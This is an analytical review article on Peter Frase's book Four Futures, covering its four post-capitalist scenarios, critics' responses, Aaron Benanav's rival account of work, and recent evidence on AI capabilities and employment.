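# Peter Frase's Four Futures: what reviewers made of it and how its arguments have aged

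## What Four Futures argues and what it assumes

*Four Futures: Life After Capitalism* is a short book about the kinds of society that might follow capitalism if machines could do all the necessary work. The left-wing publisher Verso published it in October 2016, in a series named after the American socialist magazine Jacobin. Peter Frase, its author, is an American writer and an editor at Jacobin. Around the time of publication, the interview programme This Is Hell! introduced him as a doctoral candidate in sociology at the City University of New York.

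### From a blog post to a book

The oldest part of the argument is about ownership. In *Anti-Star Trek*, a post on his own blog, Frase (2010) imagined a world with the technology of the television series Star Trek, where a device called a replicator makes any object on request and energy is practically free. He asked how anyone could preserve money, profit and class power there. His answer was to use patents and copyrights, so that people would own replicators only under licence and pay a fee for each thing they made.

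The post drew attention some months later. Jacobin's *Peter Frase's Surplus Labor* (2011) lists the blogger Matt Yglesias among those who discussed it, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a critical response. In *Anti-Star Trek Revisited*, Frase (2011) replied to Hanson that he had deliberately left out the allocation of scarce goods because he considered it an old and less interesting problem.

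A few months later, Frase reintroduced scarcity in *Four Futures*, the essay that grew into the book. Jacobin published it online in December 2011 and in its Winter 2012 issue. Frase wrote the essay during the Occupy Wall Street protests and based its framework on the socialist Rosa Luxemburg, who wrote during the First World War that bourgeois society would move either to socialism or into barbarism. He described two versions of each, or "two socialisms and two barbarisms", as quoted in *The End Is Always Near*, The New Inquiry's review of the book.

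The book keeps that scheme. According to its library record, Frase (2016), *Four futures*, has 150 pages, with an introduction, one chapter on each society, and a conclusion on "transitions and prospects". Climate is more prominent than in the essay, which discussed automation first and the environment afterwards. In the book's first sentence, Frase names two spectres haunting the Earth, ecological catastrophe and automation (quoted in Mark Karlin's interview with him for the news site Truthout, *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*).

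### The assumption that machines do all the work

In the introduction, Frase makes what he calls the strongest assumption possible, that "all need for human labor in the production process can be eliminated" and people could live at leisure while machines did everything. He does this to stay out of long-standing debates about how a society after capitalism would organise production. Anthony Galluzzo quotes both the premise and the reason in his 2017 review of the book for boundary 2. In the essay, Frase explains at more length that most writing on post-capitalist economies deals with how to manage labour once there are no bosses, and that he assumes this problem away to make other problems easier to see.

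Frase thinks the premise has some basis in fact. In 2011 he pointed to automatic car factories, computers that could diagnose illnesses, and *Race Against the Machine*, an e-book in which two MIT economists argued that automation was overtaking the sectors that had recently created the most jobs. In the book, as Szetela (2020) notes in a review for Cultural Logic, he cites Oxford researchers who estimated that nearly half of the jobs in the United States were vulnerable to automation. The estimate comes from a September 2013 paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, which led to a research programme at their university, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019). Axios' *Future* (2019) gives the exact figure as 47%.

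Frase makes a large extrapolation from 47 per cent of jobs being at risk to no need for labour at all, taking the tendency "to its logical extreme". Speaking to Karlin, he argued from history that most people once worked on farms, that manufacturing then became a main employer before shrinking in turn, and that the same drive to save on labour has now reached services and the professions. He would not rule out everyone moving into some new kind of employment again, but he was more interested in what becomes possible if they don't.

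Frase argues in the essay that an economy could stop needing human labour and still keep jobs and wages. He notes that people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted the end of work. Machines make it possible to free people from involuntary work, but a society may not use that possibility. In a line from the book quoted by the New Statesman, he writes that the gains and losses from automation depend on who owns the robots.

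### Two questions, four societies

Having assumed that machines can replace human labour, Frase first asks whether a society has enough resources. It has abundance if it can find cheap energy, extract or recycle its raw materials, and rely on the planet to give everyone a high standard of living. Otherwise it has scarcity, which includes ruined farmland and uninhabitable regions as well as shortages of oil or iron ore. A fully automated society can still face scarcity if it lacks the resources its machines use.

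Frase's second question is about power. Either all people have an equal right to share in society's wealth, or an elite controls everyone else's access to it. With two possible answers to each question, there are four combinations.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

All four futures have the same machines, so the machines can't be the cause of the differences between the societies. Frase is arguing against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. He told Karlin that he wrote about rentism partly to distance himself from futurists who expect new technology to bring a world of leisure automatically.

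*Communism* is what Frase calls abundance with equality. He means Marx's principle of giving according to ability and receiving according to need, and expressly not the Communist states of the twentieth century. His model is Star Trek, where nobody uses money and nobody has to work. People would still do things, much as volunteers write Wikipedia, and they would still compete. Frase takes this second point from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, whose characters have every material comfort and spend their energy accumulating "whuffie", a running score of their reputation. What disappears is the single ranking by money to which other kinds of standing tend to conform under capitalism. A musician's fame would not buy political influence. Because so many separate hierarchies remain, Frase concedes in the essay that "egalitarian" is in a sense the wrong word for this society.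 (The book adds a possible route there, by way of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test and no duty to work.)

The society Frase calls *rentism* still has the replicator, but companies hold copyright on the patterns it uses. The captain in Star Trek would have to pay the copyright holder for his hot Earl Grey tea. The name comes from the economic term "rent", which means money made by owning something and charging for access to it. Goods that could be nearly free stay expensive because the owners of designs can forbid copying. Frase expects such a society to be unstable, since people whose labour nobody needs will struggle to earn enough to pay the fees.

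In *socialism*, the combination of scarcity and equality, people are "not free to consume as much as they like". The replicators work, but their inputs have to be rationed, so the planning that Soviet economists applied to production is applied to consumption instead. Frase imagines that everyone receives a wage as a human right and spends it on permits to use a set amount of energy and materials. People could trade these permits among themselves. The total would be a political decision, as it already is in cap-and-trade schemes for carbon emissions. Some kind of state therefore survives, as do disputes between regions and between generations. The essay's literary reference is *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's fictional treatment of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who wanted to use prices to carry out the plan.

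Frase assumes full automation less firmly in this chapter of the book than in the essay. The P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day Four Futures by Peter Frase* quotes a passage in which he calls for a state-driven project to "mobilize resources and labor" on a scale that markets can't manage. Szetela goes further and describes Frase's socialism as a society where automation has not replaced necessary work and where national service might supply the labour. Frase's emphasis was different when he told the magazine Makery (Chardronnet (2017), in *Peter Frase*) that he hoped technology would to some degree do away with the need to manage labour. He wanted a centrally organised and, he hoped, democratically accountable system for converting energy supplies and coping with climate change.

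*Exterminism*, scarcity with hierarchy, takes its name from a word that the historian E. P. Thompson used for a different threat during the Cold War. Frase argues that employers and workers under capitalism are in conflict but also need each other. Once robots can replace the workers, employers no longer need them, and if there is too little to go round, the elite may abandon the majority or kill it. The book illustrates this with the 2013 film *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station and robots guard a vast slum on Earth. The essay, written before that film came out, used *In Time*, in which the rich live for ever and everyone else dies at 25 unless they can get more time.

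### What sort of scenarios these are

Frase calls his method social science fiction. In an excerpt from the introduction, which Verso published as Frase (2016), *What can Star Wars and Star Trek really tell us*, he explains that social science describes the world that exists and science fiction a world that might, but both try to understand everyday experience as the product of structures that nobody can see directly. He cares more about whether a story takes the construction of its society seriously than about its physics. He considers Ken MacLeod's novels of space colonisation "hard" science fiction because MacLeod knows Marxist economics and the Scottish socialist movement.

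Frase wants to avoid futurism. His example is Ray Kurzweil, whom he describes as confidently predicting computers with humanlike intelligence by 2049. Frase thinks such forecasts hide how uncertain the future is and move from one generality to another, whereas fiction works out a general idea in a particular place with particular people.

Frase calls the four societies "ideal types" in *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, a Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview about the essay. The term comes from the sociologist Max Weber and means a deliberately simplified model that brings out one principle and describes no real case. Frase cites Marx's *Capital* as his precedent, since it analyses a purely capitalist economy that never existed. In the book, he calls his own approach "deliberately hyperbolic".

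Frase acknowledges that the grid doesn't accurately describe any actual society. At the end of the essay *Four Futures*, he writes that abundance and scarcity are the ends of a scale with many points between them, as are equality and hierarchy, and he compares the societies to roads that humanity might take without ever reaching the end. He also doesn't treat the four as mutually exclusive. E-International Relations' *Review* quotes his remark from the book's conclusion that "we could get them all", with paths leading from each to all the others. He told Karlin that all four were in some ways already here. He also uses each society to write about a current issue. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, quotes him linking communism to finding meaning outside paid work, rentism to intellectual property, socialism to the climate crisis, and exterminism to militarisation.

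The scenarios have a political purpose too. David Beer's openDemocracy review, *Four futures*, highlights Frase's hope that some of his visions will prove "self-preventing", because people who see what their choices could lead to will choose differently.

### Three kinds of claim

A single page of *Four Futures* may mix several types of statement, and Frase does not sort them. They need sorting because different evidence bears on each type.

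Frase assumes full automation for the sake of argument, so that he can look at property and resources. A reader who thinks the assumption is false can still follow what he builds on it. Employment figures for a given year are evidence of how closely the real world resembles his model, but they can't refute the assumption.

Other statements are conditional. In the essay's account of rentism, for example, once wage labour has disappeared, a ruling class can keep accumulating money only by collecting rents from intellectual property. This assumes that machines do the work, goods are plentiful and the hierarchy has survived. Someone can dispute the inference without having an opinion on whether such machines will arrive. The inference also depends on how well one can answer a question Frase himself raises, which is why the owners would bother to extract money from anyone when they could replicate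 whatever they wanted. He suggests that perhaps no single owner would hold enough licences to live on, or that the owners really want power over other people.

The book also makes factual claims about real trends. Szetela reports that, according to the book, industries relying heavily on intellectual property accounted for 39% of GDP in Europe and 35% in the United States, and that Frase presents these shares as likely to grow. The accuracy of those figures doesn't depend on how automation develops, and readers can check later figures to see whether the shares grew.

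The claim that capitalism will end seems to be both a prediction and a premise. In the essay, Frase calls it the one thing we can be certain of, arguing that no social system has lasted for ever and that capitalism is more volatile than most. He gives no date. Verso advertises the book with a stronger version, in which technology and environmental threats "will inevitably push our society beyond capitalism". But the book also uses the end of capitalism as the starting point for its entire analysis. Frase predicts that something will replace the present society, but declines to predict which of the four societies will come, or in what mixture.

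## What reviewers praised and what they found missing

Frase's admirers liked his book in large part because he refuses to say which future will come. The New Statesman compared *Four Futures* with two books from 2015, Paul Mason's *PostCapitalism* and Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future*. Those three writers expect machines to make most work unnecessary, as Frase does, and they see a basic income as the way to turn this into freedom. But two of Frase's four societies are oppressive, and the magazine valued him for taking seriously the possibility that something worse than capitalism could follow it.

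Richard Coughlin, a political scientist who reviewed the book for E-International Relations, praised it for describing institutions that might replace capitalism. He argues that since the Cold War even progressive writers have tended to treat capitalism as permanent and ask only how to manage it, and that Frase's descriptions make it easier to think about alternatives.

Green, who works on development policy at Oxfam, already disliked scenario planning when he read the book. In his experience, former oil and gas planners ask a group to name some big trends, often from that week's Financial Times or Economist, and then turn them into four plausible but dull futures. Frase won him over partly with the science fiction and partly with the question about equality and hierarchy, because these exercises usually lack politics.

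Several reviewers also found the book unusually easy to read. Lucas Spiro, reviewing it for The Arts Fuse in 2016, found Frase "infinitely more approachable" than the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who also explains left-wing theory through popular culture. Spiro recommended the book to young people newly interested in socialism. Frank Pasquale, a law professor writing in Commonweal in March 2017, called the four scenarios "concise and entertaining". He thought the American left needed them because the right had been thinking more ambitiously for decades.

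The warmest praise comes from Ben Tarnoff of the Guardian, who credits Frase with "a sorely needed dose of reality" and says he lost sleep over the book. His praise appears on Penguin Random House's sales page, *Four Futures by Peter Frase*. Sales pages are a poor guide to the balance of opinion, and this one also quotes Pasquale and Szetela, who both had real reservations in their full reviews.

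Jedediah Purdy's review in the Los Angeles Review of Books probably makes the best case for the book. In the passage reprinted in e-flux Conversations' *Four possible futures*, he treats the four societies as a rough guide to where we could be heading. In a line that the bookseller World of Books quotes, he calls the book "an exercise in public thinking as a political act" and allows that in such a project even "a somewhat hysterical dystopia" deserves some attention. By that standard, exaggeration is acceptable if it helps people decide what to do. The reviewer in Peace News' *Peter Frase, Four Futures* takes a similar view, raising doubts about mass automation but still finding Frase persuasive about the value of assuming it.

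### The four-part scheme

Critics of the book's structure disagree about what is wrong with it. The New Inquiry's reviewer finds the grid clear but points out that it omits an infinite number of futures that depend on other questions. PopMatters' reviewer, in *Pondering Life Post-Capitalism in 'Four Futures'*, thinks the typology mostly gets lost as Frase wanders from one specialised debate to another. The communism chapter, for example, includes a long reflection on cryptocurrencies, and the socialism chapter discusses parking prices in Los Angeles. The reviewer also asks why Frase chose these particular scenarios, and would have preferred a book about how science fiction and left-wing political economy connect.

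Frase answers that his futures are simplified ideal types. That deals with the complaint in The New Inquiry, since simplifying is a reason to leave things out, but it doesn't excuse losing track of the model, which is the complaint in PopMatters. The first complaint still needs a more careful answer if Frase left out something that would change his results, and Coughlin suggests two possible omissions of this kind.

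Coughlin notes that Frase leaves out rival states and sets all his futures in a generic capitalist society, as if there were only one country. This omission matters most for socialism, which depends on rationing. A country could ration strictly and still suffer from the emissions of countries that didn't. In the Jacobin essay, Frase borrows the phrase "global democratic planning" from the Marxist writer Michael Löwy, which suggests that he saw the problem of scale, but the phrase alone doesn't explain how governments with competing interests would agree on a limit.

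Coughlin's other candidate is status. He finds no discussion of how recognition, meaning whom a society respects as a full member, affects who gets what. This is a little harsh, since even Galluzzo, who is otherwise much more hostile than Coughlin, credits Frase with saying that inequalities of race and gender would outlast wage labour. But saying that they would survive doesn't explain how they affect the distribution of wealth. Pasquale raises a related worry when he asks what institutions would decide a person's place in each of the many status hierarchies of Frase's communism.

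A grid like Frase's also works best when the answer to one question doesn't affect the answer to the other, but rentism makes the two hard to separate. It counts as abundance, yet most people in a rentist society can't get what they need without paying for it. Frase told Karlin that capitalism tries to "impose scarcity where none need exist", giving high rents and overpriced medicines as examples. A patient who can't afford a drug goes without it, even if it costs little to make.

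"Abundance" therefore has to mean what the machines and the planet could supply to everyone, and not what people actually get. With that definition, all four combinations are logically possible. But each question still affects the other:

- Hierarchy can use up real resources. Frase told Karlin that businesses extract materials and dump waste wherever they can, with no regard for exhaustion. If so, a rentist society may not stay abundant for long.
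- Abundance can weaken hierarchy. The P2P Foundation's reviewer argues that once machines are cheap enough for anyone to own, the rich lose their power to exclude others, and considers both of Frase's barbarisms implausible for this reason.
- Scarcity depends on how many people are sharing. In the essay, Frase calls exterminism "a communism for the few", since a small elite could live in plenty on resources that would not support everyone.

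Frase's own description also suggests that the two questions are linked. He describes the resource question, in "somewhat vulgar-Marxist terms", as fixing a society's economic base, and the political question as concerning its superstructure. Marxists generally expect the base to shape the superstructure, so it would be odd if the two varied independently. The grid can still serve as a list of possibilities, but it is a poor guide to which combinations would last. A reader who gives all four equal weight is making an assumption that Frase never argued for.

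### Technological determinism

On whether Frase is a technological determinist, two reviewers seem to contradict each other outright. The New Statesman called his book "a resounding corrective to technological determinism of all kinds". Galluzzo saw in it "a strange faith in magical machines". The disagreement mostly goes away if one separates three claims that a person might make about automation:

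- Arrival: machines that can do all the work are coming, whatever anyone does.
- Neutral design: a machine has no politics built into it, so the same machine would suit any kind of society.
- Fixed result: once the machines exist, they determine what society looks like.

Frase clearly rejects the claim of a fixed result, since he gives four societies the same machines. That is what the New Statesman was praising. Galluzzo doesn't really dispute it either, because he describes Frase's faith in technology as depending on "the right political circumstances". His attack is on the other two claims. (Neutral design is not determinism in the strict sense, but people who believe it also tend to picture technology as developing somewhere outside society.)

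Galluzzo reports that Frase considers total automation plausible within 25 years and relies on an excitable business press for support. Later in the review, "plausible" becomes "an inevitability", which is a much stronger claim. Galluzzo gives page numbers for most of what he quotes from the book but none for the 25 years, and the figure doesn't fit well with what Frase says elsewhere. Frase's essay puts no date on full automation, and a year before the book came out he told Flanders, in *More Leisure, Less Capitalism, Thanks to Tech*, that he was "doing a thought experiment" in which everything could be automated. Frase seems more likely to be repeating someone else's forecast than making his own, though only the passage in the book could settle it. Either way, "inevitability" looks like an overstatement.

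Galluzzo has a better argument about how Frase uses the assumption. He says that a novelist can assume anything, even time travel, but that Frase offers his fiction as social analysis and so ought to deal with the current debates about labour and automation instead of assuming them away. This objection is fair where Frase moves from the imagined society to advice about the present. Galluzzo calls the scenarios "policy proposals cloaked as possible scenarios", and a case for adopting a policy now can't depend on a premise assumed only for the sake of argument. The objection has much less force where Frase only asks who would hold power if machines did the work.

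Galluzzo's strongest argument is about design. He draws on the historian David Noble's study of numerical control, a way of running machine tools from coded instructions that became central to factory automation after the Second World War. According to Noble, its developers meant it to take skill and power away from workers. Galluzzo also quotes the researcher Johan Söderberg, who says that enthusiasts expect 3D printers to bring back craft work, although managers had used the same kind of technology to make factory jobs monotonous in the first place. Frase treats the 3D printer as an early version of the replicator and says little about this history. People's World's *Star Trek communism?* makes a milder version of the complaint, calling 3D printing "a kind of McGuffin device" that keeps the plot moving so that Frase needn't discuss how production would work.

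When Flanders suggested that technology is a social relation more than a thing, Frase agreed and gave the example of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in China. While labour there was plentiful, workers were cheaper than machines. Once workers began to organise and labour became scarcer, Foxconn's owner said he would look into robots. Frase also defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution, as people seeking leverage over their bosses rather than as enemies of progress.

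But these examples are about when employers buy machines, and Noble's history is about what engineers build into them. Someone could accept everything Frase says about Foxconn and still believe that the robots themselves are neutral.

Frase does say in one place that design matters. He writes in the essay that very large-scale industry "implies hierarchy no matter what social formation it is embedded in", and he hopes that 3D printers and small workshops will allow production by small collectives. This is hard to reconcile with his grid, which puts an identical replicator in all four societies. If large plants favour hierarchy and small machines favour equality, the engineers and investors who choose between them are already helping to choose the future, and the grid leaves that choice out.

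Frase treats only the end of capitalism as inevitable. The PopMatters reviewer agrees that capitalism is hardly sustainable but thinks its demise is "far from inevitable". Neither Galluzzo's criticisms nor the New Statesman's praise concerns this point.

### Political agency and the route through a basic income

If technology doesn't determine the outcome, people must, and reviewers of quite different kinds thought Frase said too little about how they would do it. Szetela finds the framework useful and notes that Frase supports campaigns for a basic income and shorter working days. But he finds no close examination of struggle in the book, and suggests reading it alongside *How to Be an Anticapitalist in the Twenty-First Century* by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who influenced Frase. The PopMatters reviewer accuses Frase of hiding behind Marx's refusal to write recipes for the cook-shops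 of the future. The New Inquiry's reviewer says that Frase has to assume a more equal society because he can't propose a way to reach it, and notes that his good futures rely more on science fiction, and less on real examples, than his bad ones.

The New Inquiry's reviewer thinks Frase wants to show what is at stake in arguments over tactics without getting stuck in them. That is a reasonable aim for a short book, and it partly defends this one. But Frase does work out one route in some detail, so readers can check how much politics that route contains.

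Frase's proposed route to communism is a universal basic income. According to the P2P Foundation's review, he takes the specifics from *A Capitalist Road to Communism*, a 1986 essay by Robert van der Veen and Philippe Van Parijs. Frase calls basic income a "non-reformist reform", the social theorist André Gorz's term for a change that people can win under capitalism but that helps them move beyond it. Critics often object that people with a basic income will leave paid work and so shrink the tax base that funds it. Frase replies that this is why the reform is non-reformist.

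Coughlin and the P2P Foundation's reviewer both retell the mechanism. It has roughly five steps, and each depends on somebody winning something:

1. The state pays everyone a share of GDP that is large enough to live on. Supporters need a majority in government and then the taxes. In the essay, Frase himself expects any individual company or rich person to resist such a tax and hope that others will pay.
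2. People turn down unpleasant work, so employers have to pay more for it, while pay falls for work that people enjoy. Workers get this without a strike, as long as the payment really has no conditions and employers can't find other people who don't receive it. Foxconn's years of cheap labour suggest how much that second condition matters.
3. Employers automate the jobs that have become expensive. Nobody has to force them, because it saves them money. But they own the new machines, and they keep the savings unless someone takes a share.
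4. People get more of what they need from cheap machines and voluntary work, outside the market. For this to happen, someone must already have stopped the owners of designs from charging for every copy. Otherwise this step leads to rentism.
5. Money matters less and less, and the basic income shrinks along with the need for it. People have to keep the payment going until free goods really do cover their needs.

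The last step depends on goods becoming free as the payment shrinks. Suppose a country pays out a quarter of its GDP, and GDP is $60,000 a head, so each person receives $15,000. If people leave paid work and GDP falls by 40 per cent, the payment falls to $9,000. Someone living on it is no worse off if the things they used to buy with the other $6,000 are now free. That might be true of many manufactured goods, but Pasquale points out that no 3D printer can replicate the best places to live in a city, and people without other income would still be paying rent out of a shrinking allowance.

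Galluzzo dismisses the account as one in which basic income plus replicators "will spontaneously lead to full communism", and observes that Frase describes communism without mentioning class struggle or collective ownership of the means of production. "Spontaneously" is unfair to the first half of the route, which rests on a serious economic argument: people who can afford to refuse bad jobs have more bargaining power, which raises wages. The word is much fairer to the second half, because higher wages give employers a reason to buy machines but don't give anyone else a reason to expect a share in them.

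A basic income could leave a class society in place. In the essay, Frase suggests that the owners in a rentist society might need to tax profits and return the money to consumers as a guaranteed income, since otherwise nobody could afford the licence fees. This is the same policy as in step 1, but here it keeps the owners in business. The outcome seems to depend on how large the payment is and who controls the machines and designs, and rising pay for unpleasant work doesn't determine either.

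Flanders asked Frase where the political power for any of this would come from. Frase said he didn't pretend to know all the answers, but named "the capacity of masses of people to disrupt". His example was the Fight for 15, the fast-food workers' campaign for a higher minimum wage. Opponents warn that higher wages will lead employers to bring in robots, which Frase thought was "not so bad" in the long run. Flanders replied that it's not so bad if your family isn't going to starve, and Frase accepted that everyone would need a secure living that didn't depend on a job.

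Much of workers' power to disrupt comes from employers needing them, and automation reduces that need. People would therefore have to win the income, and some control over the machines, while strikes could still hurt employers. Frase saw at least part of this problem. He told Flanders that disruption becomes harder when the rich can hide in fortresses and send out drones, though he didn't think the world had reached that point.

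He also told Flanders that cooperatives and open-source projects would not produce a new society without "a kind of pitched battle" and a struggle over the state, and he told Karlin that communism presupposes a fundamental change in property relations. So Frase apparently doesn't believe in a smooth transition either. But the route, as Coughlin and the P2P Foundation's reviewer describe it, includes no such battle. It explains fairly well how people might gradually stop needing wages after beating the owners, but it hardly explains how they would beat them.

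## Automation and ownership compared with the AI of the 2020s

The urgency of these political questions depends partly on how soon automation arrives, and when the book came out even a sympathetic reader could doubt that it would. Gabriel Carlyle, reviewing it for Peace News in 2017, thought nobody could deny the ecological crisis but called the automation crisis "still genuinely debatable". He cited the Oxford estimate for the United States and a figure of 35% for Britain, but added that some people considered such claims overhyped and blamed unemployment on government policy instead.

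The economic historian Aaron Benanav developed this doubt into a rival theory in *Automation and the Future of Work*, a 2019 essay that he expanded into a book the following year. He says that *Four Futures* "thoughtfully explores" what a post-scarcity society might look like. He also counts Frase among the left-wing contributors to an "automation discourse", whose members believe that machines are already displacing workers, that a largely automated society is therefore near, that such a society could be a nightmare because most people need a job to live, and that only a universal basic income can prevent that nightmare. This description only partly fits Frase. He worries about the nightmare and supports a basic income, but he assumes the automated society more than he predicts it.

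Benanav agrees that the world has too few decent jobs but disagrees about the cause. Whether firms need more or fewer workers depends on whether output grows faster than output per worker. If output grows by 5% a year and output per worker by 4%, firms need about 1% more workers each year. If those rates fall to 1% and 2%, firms need about 1% fewer workers each year, even though output per worker is growing half as fast.

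Benanav thinks something like this has happened since the 1970s. Brent Toye explains the reasoning in Socialist Project's *Post-Capitalist Futures*: as more countries built up their manufacturing, the resulting overcapacity pushed down prices and profits, firms invested less, and growth slowed. Benanav (2021), in *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, the German edition of the book, says that productivity growth has been slowing, which is nearly the opposite of what a wave of robots should cause.

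Benanav also distrusts the unemployment rate. In an interview with Notes from Below, he argued that governments have removed so many protections that people who lose a job must take whatever work they can find, so weak demand for labour appears as low pay and bad jobs (Benanav, 2020). This makes some of the usual evidence for automation ambiguous. Writers on automation cite the fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees, but Benanav attributes that fall to stagnation. Productivity is a better test, since mass automation ought to raise output per worker quickly.

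*Automation will not abolish work*, a 2021 review in Workers' Liberty, criticizes Benanav for saying almost nothing about the technology itself, but argues that this also protects him from exaggerated claims. So his theory may be right about the past fifty years and still be little help in predicting what a new kind of machine will do.

Benanav's objection to the thought experiment doesn't depend on forecasts. In an extract from his book, he proposes to "reverse this thought experiment" so that it no longer starts by assuming full automation. According to Toye, he would have everyone share the necessary work, which would leave more free time for all. This could be done without waiting for a replicator. The closest equivalent in Four Futures is its version of socialism, in which some human labour remains.

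### What AI systems can do

In the 2019 essay, Benanav wrote that digital assistants still needed people to step in before their answers and translations were good enough to rely on, a judgement that soon became outdated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

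METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its individual horizon estimates. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates human working times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase in task length was much easier to achieve from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours.

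For Frase's premise, the kind of task matters at least as much as its length. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but have a harder time where success is vague or slow to appear. A lot of necessary work is of the second kind, so the machines of late 2026 don't satisfy Frase's assumption, though they are far closer to it than anything available in 2016.

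Automation also arrived in a different order from the one Frase imagined. His 2011 Jacobin essay lists four kinds of paid work that might survive in a rentist society: designing things to be replicated, marketing them, fighting lawsuits over them, and guarding the owners. He then suggests that much of this work could also be automated. Data mining could do the marketing, software could do a lot of routine legal work, and drones could replace guards. He mentions invention last and most tentatively, saying that part of it "could one day be given to computers".

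Frase illustrated abundance with the 3-D printer. From late 2022, the public instead got generative AI, which produces text, code and images. *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing* (Demarty, 2025), an article by a software engineer for the communist Weekly Worker, lists writing documents, generating code and translating among the early uses of ChatGPT. Machines became good at making designs, but factories still made most physical objects.

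Generative AI matters for rentism because Frase's owners earn their income from designs. He expected replicators to make objects cheap while a small "creative class" kept inventing new patterns. If software can produce patterns too, each existing pattern faces more competition. Frase had already named this as the main danger to a rentist company, whose licences might become less popular than a rival's. Generative AI increases that danger and gives owners a reason to charge for the software that makes the patterns.

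### What has happened to jobs

The Oxford estimate was about what technology might become able to do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne sorted 702 occupations by how easily computers might take them over, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not try to forecast how many jobs would actually be lost. Other writers often ignored that distinction. Toye, for instance, describes the paper as predicting that AI would replace 47% of American jobs "in the near future".

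Frey and Osborne reappraised their work in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They had originally argued that creativity and social intelligence help protect a job from computers. They now thought AI had weakened this protection, especially for remote work, but that meeting someone in person had kept its value. They also expected AI to let less skilled people into some occupations, where the extra competition might reduce pay more than the number of jobs. Their original estimate covers the period to 2033, so it hasn't failed yet, but far fewer than 47% of jobs have disappeared.

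The best evidence of an effect on employment concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by the share of their tasks that AI can do, while allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such fall.

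The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, with data up to June, found that the gap had grown to 19%. This figure compares these young people's employment with that of their less exposed peers, and doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment among those peers had gone from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated where people mainly use AI to replace tasks. The three economists found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

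Demarty offers a competing explanation for the shortage of junior software jobs, attributing much of it to the end of near-zero interest rates, after which technology companies shed staff and never rehired them. That probably explains some of the shortage in his industry, but the gap in the payroll data remains when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for exposure to rising interest rates. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have proved a cause.

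Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the US government's household survey. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, and compared them with graduates in the previous four summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate wasn't significantly higher than in earlier years either.

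These two results are compatible. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. Benanav makes this point about the unemployment rate, and it applies even if he is wrong about the cause. French evidence also suggests a change in hiring more than a loss of jobs. Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes a sharper fall in permanent hires of young people in the more exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

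The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The question about job loss misses people whom firms never hired, and the payroll study finds most of the effect among them.

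Low use of AI can't explain why displacement is so limited, at least not on its own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025, so many people evidently use the tools and keep their jobs.

The effect on pay is less clear. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use the AI model Claude. They report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations most exposed to AI after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found roughly the reverse, that employment adjusted and base pay did not, so neither result looks settled.

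If Edlich and Slok are right, employers are keeping gains that would otherwise have gone to workers, and the labour share should fall. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. In an economy of around $30 trillion, a total loss of that size would reduce the labour share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A much larger fall would need another cause, or a much larger effect of AI than they found.

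### Who collects the rent

Frase bases his argument about rentism on the control that intellectual property gives its owners. In the essay he borrows an example from the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine. Someone who makes a cup of coffee can drink it or sell it, but normally can't sell it and then tell the buyer how to drink it. Patents and copyrights give their owners roughly that kind of control over buyers, and the owners in a rentist society get their income from it.

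Such a society needs people to enforce the licences. Frase uses the term "guard labour", from the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev, for work that protects property claims and produces nothing. The society also needs customers who can pay. Apart from a guaranteed income, Frase considers paying people for meaningless tasks, printing money, letting consumers borrow, and hiring servants purely as a mark of status. He doesn't expect any of these to remove the tendency towards underemployment.

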